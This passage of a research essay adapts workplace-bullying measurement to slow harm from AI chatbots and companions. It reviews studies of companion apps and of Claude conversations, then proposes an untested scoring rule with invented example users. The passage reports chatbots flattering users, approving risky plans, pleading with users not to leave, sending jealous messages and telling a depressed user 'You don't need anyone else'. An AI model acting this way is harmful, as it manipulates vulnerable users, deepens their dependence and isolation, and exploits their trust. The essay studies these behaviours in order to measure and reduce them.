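Nielsen and colleagues still call a real or perceived power imbalance "a necessary condition" for labelling mistreatment as bullying. This is a claim about what the word means, so a survey can't refute it. But the two studies are evidence against the claim that mistreatment harms people only if they feel weaker than the perpetrator. An instrument that required targets to feel powerless would exclude some people who are anxious and looking for another job because of how their colleagues treat them.

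One way to keep the power criterion is to argue that frequent mistreatment itself shows an imbalance, since few people would put up with weekly humiliation if they could stop it. Both Norwegian papers consider this explanation, which is plausible for workers but makes a separate test of power redundant, because counting the acts already measures the imbalance.

The argument doesn't apply to chatbots. A user may be told every evening that they are right and not try to stop it simply because they enjoy it. Frequent flattery is therefore not evidence that the user is powerless, and an assessor would need to look for a power imbalance separately.

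That may be worth doing because power seemed to matter most when exposure was low, where workers who felt powerless were more anxious and more inclined to leave. Someone assessing slow harm from a chatbot is concerned with mild replies, which resemble incivility more than severe bullying. Evidence of a power disparity could therefore justify taking a mild pattern seriously, but the research on workers gives little support for requiring such evidence.

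### A user who can close the app

Leaving a chatbot is usually easier than leaving a job, and many people do it. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Six of the relationships had ended. Users can also choose a companion's personality and backstory, which nobody can do with a colleague.

However, a power disparity can also make it hard to stop the acts or resist their influence. One woman in the study argued with her companion about its habit of turning every topic toward sex, but the companion kept doing it. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18 people who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, a participant told a chatbot to stop asking questions. It replied that it would stop bothering the user, so the chatbot still sent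 the last message. People who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have even more trouble resisting its influence because they don't recognize it as influence.

Leaving is harder when the user has more to lose, and emotional dependence can greatly increase that loss. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dependence in 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They accept that people can rely on an AI for comfort without any problem, but consider it overreliance when the reliance is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. Annotators checked the transcripts for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, for 35 kinds of harm that had to be linked to the AI.

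At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts, and harm appeared in 10.5%. The 63.2% includes mild behaviours, such as talking to a chatbot as if it had lived experience, which many people may do for fun. Stronger signs were less common, with users seeking comfort from the AI itself in 16 transcripts and giving it authority over emotionally important judgements in 13. Five transcripts contained 61% of the user messages that the annotators marked.

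Serious dependence may heavily affect a small group of users, though volunteers who donate their chats may not be typical. Nguyen and colleagues found that recurring signs of overreliance often accompanied harm. Some of that overlap results from the categories themselves, because dependence appears among both the 14 behaviours and the 35 harms.

Perceived authority is another source of power. Unlike a manager, whom an employer appoints, a chatbot has only the authority that its user gives it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was "a very smart thing to do", and she came to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often. The user can withdraw this authority at any time, but has little reason to while the answers are pleasant.

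Stored memories make it harder to switch companions, because a new one would not know the user's birthday, worries or private jokes. Several participants in the companion study felt closer to their AI because it recalled small details. Memory is also useful because it saves users from repeatedly explaining events such as a divorce, so its presence shows only that they would lose something by leaving.

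Constant availability strengthens the other sources of power. Most targets of workplace bullying can go home at night, while a companion stays on the user's phone. Vecchione and colleagues collected diaries that recorded sessions of up to four hours, some during cooking or work shifts. Constant availability does not by itself make a service powerful, but a chatbot that always answers can gradually replace the friends a person might otherwise call, which leaves the person with more to lose by giving it up.

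### How reliance develops

Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 participants and followed some of them through diaries, focus groups and exit interviews over six months. They describe how participants typically came to rely on a chatbot for care. Most began with practical tasks such as drafting emails. They also lacked other support, because therapy was expensive, they had moved away from friends or they didn't want to burden anyone. Their questions gradually became more personal, often without their noticing. One participant noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

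The chatbot's validation and follow-up questions then made it part of people's routines, and some became attached to it. One man who cut back after using it for hours at a time described "a little bit of withdrawal". Many participants knew about the risks of dependence and flattery but kept using it because they had nothing better.

Everyone in the study already used a chatbot for emotional support at least once a week, so it can't show how many people start to rely on one and then stop. It does show how informal power can grow without any hostile act. The chatbot's power over a person depends partly on its own behaviour and partly on whether the person can afford a therapist, so the same replies could give it great power over one user and almost none over another. A chat log may not show which kind of user someone is. Taking the chatbot away would also be a poor remedy for someone who has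 no other support, even if the dependence is harmful.

### The company behind the chatbot

The company that runs a chatbot has powers over users that the model lacks. The company decides what the chatbot remembers, what it costs, which notifications it sends and when a new model replaces the old one. These powers resemble an employer's formal power because they exist from the first day and don't depend on the user's feelings.

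A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* had spent months building a romantic companion on ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he said, the change "lobotomized" her. He tried to recreate her on another platform but got only "a xerox of a Xerox". The model had no part in OpenAI's decision. Vecchione and colleagues point out that users typically have no say in such updates and no record of what changed.

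We can think of an organization as the bully. Suppose a call centre sets targets so high that supervisors can meet them only by timing toilet breaks and shouting at slow staff. Replacing one supervisor would change little, because the next would face the same targets. Similarly, a company that rewards long conversations could keep producing clingy AI companions, whichever model it used. The person with the power to stop this would be a manager at the company.

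Chen and Hiniker make a similar argument about companions. They use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to care for a relationship to serve the product at the user's expense. For example, one companion repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved it. As with the manipulative farewells, it is unclear whether anyone at the company designed such pleas.

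Some features are easier to trace to their source. When a woman visited her boyfriend in another city, her companion sent messages to her phone such as "why are you with a person and not me right now?" The model may have generated the jealous wording on its own, but the messages could reach her outside the app only because the company had built notifications. In another case, a user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a fictional person with a mental illness. That creator shares some of the responsibility, but the company can still change or remove the character.

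An assessor should record the model's power over the user separately from the company's control of the product. If a woman can't bring herself to say goodbye to a companion, her attachment gives the model power over her, and better replies might reduce that power. They won't help if she stays because the company won't let her export five years of memories. Companies can also use their power to protect people. An update that stops a companion from pleading might upset users but still be good for them.

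### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how assistants affect people's control over their lives. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes the assistant studied. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

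The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measures the potential for these outcomes. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them, call their partner "toxic" or write all their romantic messages, which the user then sends word for word.

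Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment and found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Some users sent a message the AI had drafted and later expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

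A power disparity is a feature of the relationship that may lead to disempowerment in this sense. The study rates four such features or circumstances separately from disempowerment and calls them amplifying factors.

| Factor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | Regularly puts the AI's judgement above their own | Submits to the AI as a supreme or divine authority |
| Attachment | Strong bond that substitutes for other relationships | Sense of identity bound up with the AI |
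| Reliance and dependency | Difficulty functioning without the AI | Unable to function without it |
| Vulnerability | Acute distress or major disruption in life | Crisis or immediate danger |

Potential for disempowerment mostly rose with the severity of each factor. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, actual disempowerment was also more common when the factors were more severe, especially for authority projection and attachment. This fits the idea that informal power makes a chatbot's mistakes more damaging. But the same model rated both the factors and disempowerment from the same transcript, and the categories overlap. For example, a user who says "I only trust your ethical guidance" is both giving the AI authority and handing over moral judgement.

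In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was below average when people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, probably because regret was often among the signs that this had happened. It was still above average when people had adopted false beliefs, so a company that relied on ratings to find harm could miss these users.

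Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common in conversations that users rated. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. More than 95% of Claude's severity ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this is a lenient standard. The scale has only four levels, so rating a moderate case as mild would count as agreement.

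The study's most important limitation for slow harm is that it looked at each conversation in isolation. A woman who asks Claude to write one difficult message to her brother might receive the same rating as a woman who has asked it to write every message to him for a year, though only the second may have lost the habit of speaking to him herself.

### Vulnerable users

Vulnerability was the most common severe factor in the Claude conversations, appearing in about one in 300. It differs from the other three because it can exist without any relationship to the AI. A man whose wife died last week is vulnerable even if he has never used a chatbot. If he asks one for a soup recipe, it has no more power over him than a cookbook does. A cheerful executive who consults an AI assistant before answering any email gives it considerable power but isn't vulnerable in this sense.

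Vulnerability still matters because it can make the same reply more harmful and may make dependence more likely. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika with nine simulated high-risk users, covering four mental health conditions and incel identity (identification with an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them). Each simulated user exchanged 40 pairs of messages with Replika to establish a history, then went through a series of risky scenarios. GPT-5 judged whether each of Replika's 1,674 replies was harmful and agreed with human labels in 86.8% of the cases checked.

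| Simulated user | Harmful replies | Highest rate in a scenario written for that user |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 26.6% | 62.5% (compensating for eating, and fear of social judgement) |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 14.5% | 56.2% (substance use) |
| Depression | 11.6% | 46.9% (withdrawal from others) |
| Incel identity | 7.5% | 31.2% (violent fantasy) |
| Anxiety | 7.3% | 0% (all four scenarios) |

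Each kind of simulated user faced different scenarios, so Replika's worse treatment of users with eating disorders may reflect the topics rather than the condition. A user who plans to skip meals gives a chatbot an obvious chance to approve of something dangerous, while a user who doubts their medication may not. All users also went through five common scenarios, but the paper reports those results for everyone together. Every simulated user had a risk condition, so the test can't show whether vulnerability itself made Replika's replies worse.

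Almost all the harmful replies in the test were supportive or echoed what the user had said. When a user announced a plan to do something risky, 71.8% of supportive or echoing replies were harmful. The researchers repeated the test on Character.ai and found a higher overall rate, 35.7%, and the same kind of reply again caused most of the harm.

In the scenario about withdrawal, Replika told a depressed user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A reply like this could use the user's vulnerability to give the chatbot more power over them. The user is already isolated, and if they believe the reply, they will have even fewer people to turn to. An assessor who recorded only that the user was depressed would miss the chatbot's contribution to the power disparity.

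### Coercive control

Research on abusive partners also defines harm by its pattern. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI responds to women in abusive relationships, describes coercive control as a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that erodes a person's freedom of action. It cites Evan Stark's 2007 work on the subject. In its opening example, a woman has stopped arguing with a partner who wants to know her location at all times. She asks an AI assistant to write the apology he expects.

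This example shows a weakness in counting negative acts. Once the woman gives in, her partner no longer needs to shout or threaten, so he may commit fewer hostile acts just as his control becomes complete. A bullying questionnaire that measured how often he had shouted in the last six months could show an improvement.

The same thing can happen with a companion. The woman whose companion sent jealous messages to her phone had started calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend" because the companion responded a little better to that. If it had then stopped complaining, a count of jealous replies would have dropped to zero while she was still censoring herself. The concept of coercive control draws attention to such changes in the target's behaviour, and it also covers acts that sound affectionate, such as wanting to know where someone is.

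*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) draws on coercive control and other theories to label the output of AI agents. It links coercive control to isolation, secrecy, surveillance, restricted autonomy and dependency. Its benchmark has 110 prompts, half from people who want to manipulate someone and half from people who may be the targets of manipulation. An agent running a small open model gave harmful help in 69% of the manipulators' cases. A filter built on the labels removed all the harmful help that an automated judge could detect.

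These results concern a person who uses AI against another person, so they don't show how often a chatbot controls its own user. The labels might still help measure that, but they need context. For example, a user asked whether a chat partner was being manipulative by claiming to be the only one who understood them. The agent answered sensibly, but one version of the filter blocked the answer because it discussed exclusivity. People also found the judgements difficult. Three annotators agreed well on whether the agent had refused (a reliability of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on whether it had given harmful help (0.49).

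Coercive control fits chatbots badly in other respects. An abusive partner can take someone's keys, wait outside their office or hurt them, whereas a companion's threats work only while the user cares about the companion or takes the threats seriously. Surveillance also differs. A company may store everything a user types, but an abusive partner monitors someone to enforce rules. If a user asked for a possessive character, a jealous message may be part of a role-play that the user could stop at any time.

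Stark's concept also misses some subtler cases. The tired woman became isolated as the assistant kept endorsing her evenings at home. Stark's concept would not readily identify this as control, because the assistant set no rules, didn't ask her to report her movements and never objected to her colleagues.

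## From criteria to a classification rule

To decide whether the tired woman's five months of replies form a harmful pattern, an assessor has to turn the criteria into measurements and set a threshold. Bullying researchers have done this for workers in several ways, with widely different results.

### Two methods, several prevalence rates

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask about bullying. They either ask people about a list of acts (the behavioural experience method) or ask people whether they have been bullied (the self-labelling method), with or without giving a definition. *The impact of methodological moderators on prevalence rates of workplace bullying* (Nielsen, Matthiesen and Einarsen, 2010) combined 102 estimates from 86 samples with 130,973 people. The average rate was 11.3% for self-labelling with a definition, 14.8% for lists of acts and 18.1% for self-labelling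 without a definition.

A definition probably lowers the rate because, without one, someone who had a single row with a manager may answer yes. Conway, Høgh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Cut-Off Points for the Short-Negative Act Questionnaire*, told Danish employees that bullying involves acts that are repeated over a long period and "difficult to defend oneself against", so the question already included repetition, duration and power disparity.

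Lists of acts identify some people who would not say they had been bullied. Conway and colleagues point out that some targets find it hard to admit that they are victims, and that a list may remind people of incidents they had forgotten. But a list also counts people who experienced the acts and did not regard them as bullying. In a Japanese dataset cited by *Socioeconomic Determinants of Bullying in the Workplace*, self-labelling with a definition gave a rate of 5.9% and a list gave 9.0%. Because both figures come from the same dataset, they are better evidence that the method affects the rate than a comparison between studies would be. Across studies, rates from random and non-random samples differed by 8.7 percentage points, more than the gap between any two methods.

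*Correlations among workplace bullying, work stress, and social support* states that lists of acts typically give higher rates than self-labelling. The 18.1% figure suggests that this difference depends on whether the self-labelling question includes a definition. Users who enjoy flattery would rarely call it harmful, so a rule for chatbots has to start from the chatbot's acts.

### Adding up 22 answers

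Workers rate how often they have experienced each of 22 acts on a scale from 1 to 5 (never, now and then, monthly, weekly, daily). Researchers add these ratings to get an NAQ-R score from 22 to 110.

Very different experiences can produce the same total. A worker who has met eleven of the acts "now and then" scores 33, as does a worker who has met two acts daily and one weekly. The woman whose colleagues refuse every day to speak to her, but do nothing else on the list, scores only 26, the highest total a single act can produce. A chatbot version scored this way would miss most harm that consists of one kind of reply.

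Adding the answers also assumes that the step from "never" to "now and then" is as large as the step from "weekly" to "daily", and that all the acts are equally serious. Notelaers and colleagues criticize both assumptions.

### How Norwegian researchers arrived at 33 and 45

In 2013, Guy Notelaers and Ståle Einarsen used Norwegian data to set the cut-off scores of 33 and 45 that many studies still use. *Rocking at 81 and Rolling at 34*, by Petrović, Vukelić and Čizmić, explains the method. Notelaers and Einarsen first needed a separate way to decide who was a true case, which researchers call a gold standard. For the lower cut-off, true cases were people who reported being bullied at least "now and then" and whose symptoms of anxiety and depression made them probable psychiatric cases. For the higher cut-off, true cases were people who reported being bullied at least weekly and whose symptoms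 needed treatment.

Any cut-off can then miss true cases or flag other people. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that score at or above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 33, if 80 of 100 true cases score at least 33, the sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of everyone else that scores below the cut-off. If 810 of 900 other workers score below 33, the specificity is 90%. Lowering the cut-off finds more true cases but also flags more people who are not cases.

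A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is 1 if some cut-off separates the groups perfectly and about 0.5 if the score is no better than chance. Notelaers and Einarsen chose the cut-offs where sensitivity plus specificity was highest. Scores below 33 meant no bullying, scores from 33 to 44 meant an early stage of bullying, and scores of 45 and above meant severe bullying.

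Setting cut-offs this way is less arbitrary than picking a number, but the cut-offs depend on the gold standard, which here includes the worker's own label. They identify people who answer like distressed workers who call themselves bullied, and few chatbot users would give themselves such a label.

### The cut-offs in other workplaces

Petrović and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,998 Serbian employees and four gold standards. Each combined self-labelling with at least one other sign of trouble:

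| Added to self-labelling | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off | True cases among people at or above the higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor health | 36 | 50 | 9% |
| Low life satisfaction | 34 | 67 | 23% |
| Thoughts of leaving the job | 34 | 61 | 21% |
| All three | 40 | 81 | 24% |

The Serbian researchers preferred 34 as the lower cut-off and 81 as the higher one. Most of the gap between 45 in Norway and 81 in Serbia seems to come from a stricter definition of a true case, since the Serbian standard that most resembles the Norwegian one gives 50. Only 0.4% of the Serbian sample, about eight people, met all the conditions behind the score of 81.

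The lower cut-off, a score of 34, identified every true case under its standard but also wrongly flagged 31.8% of the sample. The average Serbian employee scored 33.67, just below the threshold, and the median was 30. Petrović and colleagues consider such cut-offs useful for assessing an organization rather than for identifying individual victims.

Researchers nevertheless apply the Norwegian cut-offs in very different settings. Al-Laham, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating workplace bullying through authentic leadership*, surveyed 205 available nurses at two Jordanian hospitals and classed 53.2% as severely bullied. The average answer was 2.17 per item, or about 48 in total, so even the average score counted as severe bullying. Bullying may be very common in those hospitals, but the cut-off may also count heavy workloads and other strains of nursing as bullying.

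In *Workplace bullying in midwifery*, Rao and Tootell (2025) classed 44.3% of 113 New Zealand midwives and student midwives as severely bullied. They recruited people who had experienced bullying in the past five years, so this figure is not a prevalence rate. About 39% of respondents scored below 33 on the questionnaire, perhaps because it covers only six months and their bullying had already ended. Nobody reported threats of violence on the questionnaire, yet one respondent wrote about being threatened, pushed and "locked in a drug room". A low score for recent acts therefore does not rule out a grave event.

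### Cut-offs and depression in Denmark

Conway and colleagues checked whether people above a cut-off were more often depressed. They gave 4,882 Danish employees a nine-item version of the questionnaire, which covered the past 12 months and was scored from 9 to 45. They set the cut-offs without any health measure, by comparing scores with whether employees said they had been bullied after reading a definition. The cut-offs were 12 for occasional bullying and 16 for frequent bullying. An employee who experienced three of the nine acts "now and then" during the year would reach 12.

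The odds ratios in the next table compare each group with the lowest-scoring one and are adjusted for gender, age, living alone and sense of coherence (roughly, how manageable and meaningful people find their lives).

| Score | Share of employees | Diagnosed with depression | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | 74.1% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 12–15 | 20.1% | 2.6% | 3.55 (1.98–6.38) |
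| 16 or more | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.90 (2.93–11.88) |

Interviewers made the diagnoses three to five months after the survey, which is better than relying on one questionnaire to measure both bullying and depression. But only 286 people had an interview, so the diagnosis rates are probably too low, and the study did not establish who was depressed at the start. In a meta-analysis of 13 samples, Nielsen and Einarsen found that bullying predicted later mental health problems about as well as mental health problems predicted later reports of bullying. The Danish cut-offs identify groups with more depression, but they may not mark the point where bullying starts to cause it.

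The study also shows that a seemingly accurate cut-off can be wrong about most of the people it flags. For frequent bullying, a score of 16 had a sensitivity of 88.0% and a specificity of 94.7%. But only 29 employees (0.6%) said they were bullied frequently, while about 283 scored 16 or more, so only about one in eleven of the people flagged was a true case.

### Finding groups without a cut-off

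Latent class analysis needs no gold standard. It assumes that a population contains several hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. It estimates how large each group is, how likely its members are to give each answer, and how likely each person is to belong to it. For example, if people who report gossip also tend to report exclusion, a group in which both are common may explain the link.

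Notelaers and colleagues applied this method to the nine-item questionnaire in a separate sample of 7,790 employees from 38 Belgian organizations. They settled on four groups:

| Group | Share of employees | Average answer (1–5) | Physical symptoms (out of 10) | Sick days in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not bullied | 31.9% | 1.08 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Infrequent criticism of their work | 41.0% | 1.38 | 4 | 8.3 |
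| Occasionally bullied | 23.6% | 1.86 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Severe targets | 3.5% | 2.93 | 6 | 18.8 |

The groups differ in the kinds of acts they report as well as the number. Occasionally bullied employees reported gossip and criticism, but about half or more had never experienced any given isolating act, such as being ignored. Severe targets often reported isolating acts too. A total score could hide this difference, which might matter for chatbots. A user who hears many kinds of mildly annoying remarks may be in less trouble than one whose companion also discourages contact with friends.

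The method still involves judgement. By the usual measure, more than four groups fit best until the researchers allowed some pairs of answers to be linked within a group. The model would still put an estimated 17% of people in the wrong group. The health figures also come from one survey, so they can't show that bullying caused the extra sick days. Latent class analysis could find common patterns in many users' chatbot logs, but someone would still have to find out which patterns harm people.

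### Does bullying need its own category?

*Incivility, social undermining, bullying…oh my!* (Hershcovis, 2011) argues that the concepts used in workplace aggression research overlap, and that it is unclear whether having so many adds much knowledge. Its meta-analysis, summarized in *Workplace Bullying* (Hershcovis, Reich and Niven, 2015), found that bullying, abusive supervision, incivility and social undermining (behaviour that damages a person's relationships at work) differed little or not at all in the size of their consequences.

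A serious objection to using the bullying criteria for chatbots is that incivility may have the same consequences as bullying. Incivility is mild rudeness with unclear intent, and it need not involve months of exposure or a power disparity. If its consequences are the same, these extra criteria may not help anyone predict harm. Researchers could instead study mistreatment in general and measure features such as frequency, intensity and power as separate variables, which would show whether each one makes a difference.

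One reply is that bullying has distinctive features despite the overlap, as Baillien, Escartín, Gross and Zapf concluded when they compared it with other conflicts. The severe targets in Belgium also took more than twice as many sick days as employees who were not bullied. Severe targets are few, so a correlation across a whole workforce mainly reflects people with much less exposure to bullying.

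Later evidence mostly supports Hershcovis. Gerhardt, Semmer and colleagues (2021), in *How are social stressors at work related to well-being and health?*, combined 557 studies with 387,407 participants. The average correlation with poorer well-being, attitudes and behaviour at work was 0.32 for both bullying and incivility. The type of mistreatment did make a difference for some outcomes, including physical well-being and job satisfaction, but not for others, such as burnout and absenteeism.

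Physical violence had a correlation of only 0.17, but this doesn't mean it is less harmful than rudeness. Gerhardt and colleagues explain that rare events can produce small correlations even when they greatly raise the risk for the people affected. The correlation between smoking and lung cancer is about 0.10, although smoking multiplies the risk by eleven. Similarly, a chatbot behaviour that barely changes the average user's loneliness could still do great harm to a few people.

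Similar correlations also don't show that repetition, duration and power are irrelevant. Many bullying studies use a questionnaire total that doesn't measure power, so comparing them with incivility studies is a weak test of the criteria. Gerhardt and colleagues describe bullying as the general experience of being devalued, plus powerful sources, high frequency and long duration. They recommend measuring these features together, because researchers can't otherwise tell which of them predict harm. A rule for chatbots should do the same and report each measurement separately, even if it also produces a total.

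### A rule for chatbots

No published instrument appears to combine the four criteria for chatbots. The rule below is new and untested. Its thresholds are conventions, as Leymann's six-month minimum probably was, and it is meant to show what such a rule would have to measure.

An assessor would first look for grave acts, such as encouraging suicide, and respond to any of them at once. For milder acts, the assessor would measure one kind, such as pleas to stay, over 24 weeks. A reply that the user welcomed would count only if it conflicted with their stated aims or they had mistaken it for something else.

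| Measure | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts per week, on average | Under 1 | 1 to under 3 | 3 or more |
| Conversations containing the act | Under 5% | 5% to under 25% | 25% or more |
| Weeks with at least one act | Under 6 | 6–11 | 12 or more |
| Trend | Steady or falling | The rate rises over at least three four-week periods in a row | The acts become graver |
| User's ability to stop | No sign of difficulty | Has tried to stop or leave, with difficulty | Has tried repeatedly and failed |

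The assessor can apply either a strict rule or a graded score to these measures. The strict rule follows the 2011 definition of bullying and classifies a pattern as chronic harm only if it meets all four criteria: there is at least one act a week on average, at least 12 weeks contain an act, the trend is upward, and the user has had difficulty stopping. For the graded score, the assessor adds the points, from 0 to 10, and looks more closely at any pattern with a total of 4 or more.

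### Four invented users

The first user is a heavy user who is doing well. She has 35 conversations a week with a companion, and in 2% of them it hints that it will be lonely without her. She finds this funny, sees her friends often and leaves her phone at home when she goes hiking.

The tired woman is slowly becoming isolated. She talks to her assistant six times a week and told it at the start that she hoped to make friends. Twice a week for 22 weeks, it encourages her to stay in.

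Another user talks to a companion about football four times a week. One night he writes that he wants to die, and it encourages him. It never does anything like this again.

The last user is dependent but satisfied. He has 20 conversations a week with a companion that responds to 10% of his goodbyes in the first month, and 50% in the sixth, by pleading with him to stay. He has tried three times to take a week off and came back within a day each time. He says the relationship is the best he has ever had.

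| Measure | Heavy user who is well | Slowly isolated user | Single severe event | Dependent but satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts in 24 weeks | 17 | 44 | 1 | 140 |
| Acts per week | 0.7 (0 points) | 1.8 (1 point) | 0.04 (0 points) | 5.8 (2 points) |
| Conversations containing the act | 2% (0) | 31% (2) | 1% (0) | 29% (2) |
| Weeks with at least one act | 12 (2) | 22 (2) | 1 (0) | 24 (2) |
| Trend | Steady (0) | Steady (0) | None (0) | Rising (1) |
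| Ability to stop | No sign of difficulty (0) | No sign of difficulty (0) | No sign of difficulty (0) | Repeated failure (2) |
| Graded score | 2 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Meets the strict rule? | No | No | No | Yes |

The strict rule selects only the man who says he is happy. It misses the tired woman because the replies didn't increase and she never tried to stop them, although she is the one losing contact with her colleagues. The graded score selects both, but it gives no points to the man whose companion encouraged him to die, so it would be dangerous without the separate check for grave acts.

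The heavy user's two points come entirely from how much she talks to the companion. If she doubled her use to 70 conversations a week, her expected score would rise to 3, and at 150 it would reach 4, even though the companion behaved the same way towards her. An assessor who saw only the total could mistake very heavy use for a problem. The separate measures would show that the rate is low, the trend is steady and there is no sign that she has trouble stopping.

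Another weakness of the graded score is that three of its five measures concern how often the acts occur, so frequency can contribute six of the ten points. The research on workers doesn't establish that this weighting is right. The score is therefore better for deciding whose case to examine first than for measuring how badly someone has suffered.

The dependent man's score of 9 shows that the companion puts growing pressure on him and that he has trouble leaving, but not that it harms him. He might be losing sleep and money, or he might be a lonely man with a pleasant, if clingy, companion. Similarly, another woman might have a log identical to the tired woman's but spend every weekend with old friends she never mentions to the assistant. An assessor would need information from outside the conversations to tell such people apart.

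### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate rule would make many mistakes if chronic harm were rare. Suppose that 0.5% of a chatbot's users are suffering it. This figure is an assumption, because nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that the rule has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, which would be impressive for such a difficult judgement. Among 100,000 users, the results would be:

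| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not harmed | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,390 | 97,610 | 100,000 |

Only 400 of the 2,390 flags, about one in six, are correct. Most are wrong because the rule flags 2% of unharmed users, and there are far more unharmed users than harmed ones. Finding every harmed user would raise the share of correct flags only to about one in five. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.6%.

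A second check could reduce the false flags. If it were as accurate as the rule and its mistakes were independent of the rule's, 320 harmed and about 40 unharmed users would remain flagged, so 89% of the flags would be correct. But the two checks together would now miss 180 of the 500 harmed users. Their mistakes would also probably not be independent if both used the same log. Asking users about their lives would provide new information, but it raises questions about privacy and consent.

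The consequences of a flag should depend on how often flags are wrong. If a flag only makes a companion stop pleading at goodbyes, the 1,990 unharmed users lose very little. If it closes their accounts or alerts their families, many people will suffer for no reason. Petrović and colleagues similarly regard broad preventive measures in workplaces as harmless, but warn that a close search for victims could threaten people whom the questionnaire has classified wrongly.

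A rule that is poor at identifying individuals can still help to compare products. If a company knows the rule's accuracy, it can estimate how many users are harmed without knowing who they are:

share harmed = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, 2.39% of users are flagged, and the formula correctly gives 0.5%. If another product had 3.17% of its users flagged, the estimate would be 1.5%, three times as high. When harm is rare, though, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate greatly. If the true specificity were 97.7% instead of 98%, a flagged share of 2.39% would mean that only about 0.1% of users were harmed.

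### What could validate the rule?

All these calculations assume that someone can tell who is really harmed. The workplace cut-offs relied on people who called themselves bullied, and a chatbot study could similarly ask users whether the chatbot had harmed them. But the dependent man would say no, and the tired woman might never have connected her isolation with the assistant.

Wanting to leave would be a poor substitute, although in Serbia, combining self-labelling with thoughts of leaving the job gave more accurate cut-offs than combining it with poor health or low life satisfaction. A chatbot user who enjoys being flattered doesn't want to leave, and one who does want to leave may simply find the product boring.

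Asking people again after they have stopped using a chatbot might work better, because they could compare their lives with and without it. Some might realize only then how rarely they had seen their friends while using it. But people who stop probably differ from those who continue, and someone who has just ended an intense attachment may judge it too harshly or too fondly.

Researchers could also measure an outcome that does not require users to blame the chatbot. They would have to choose it before looking at the scores and match it to the chatbot's act. For replies that encourage staying home, they could count how often users meet others in person. For pleas to keep chatting, they could measure lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down. For flattery, they could test whether users still seek and accept honest criticism. A general measure such as depression would also help, but it might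 miss someone who is cheerful and increasingly alone.

Researchers could also use the user's own aims as a standard. The tired woman said she wanted to make friends, so they could check after six months whether she had. This doesn't require her to feel harmed or anyone else to decide how sociable she should be. It would not work for the many users who never state an aim, and failing to make friends in a new city is common even without a chatbot.

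None of these outcomes alone would show that the chatbot was responsible, since people who are already withdrawing may have high scores. To test this, researchers could run a randomized trial in which they calculate every participant's score and then give a randomly chosen half a version of the chatbot without the negative act. If the rule identifies harm that the act causes, people with high scores should benefit more from the change than people with low scores. The researchers would have to keep the trial short and exclude grave acts, because leaving anyone exposed to those would be wrong.

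In such a trial, the dependent man might find it easier to say goodbye and might sleep better, even though he had never complained. If he slept no better and missed the pleas, his score of 9 would have measured pressure but not harm.

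## Recording slow harm in practice

Any rule for finding slow harm needs records that cover months of one person's use, but most public records of harm from AI describe incidents. The AI Incident Database held more than 750 in 2024, from self-driving car accidents to discrimination by algorithms. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system played a part. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) called the database's definition "eventy".

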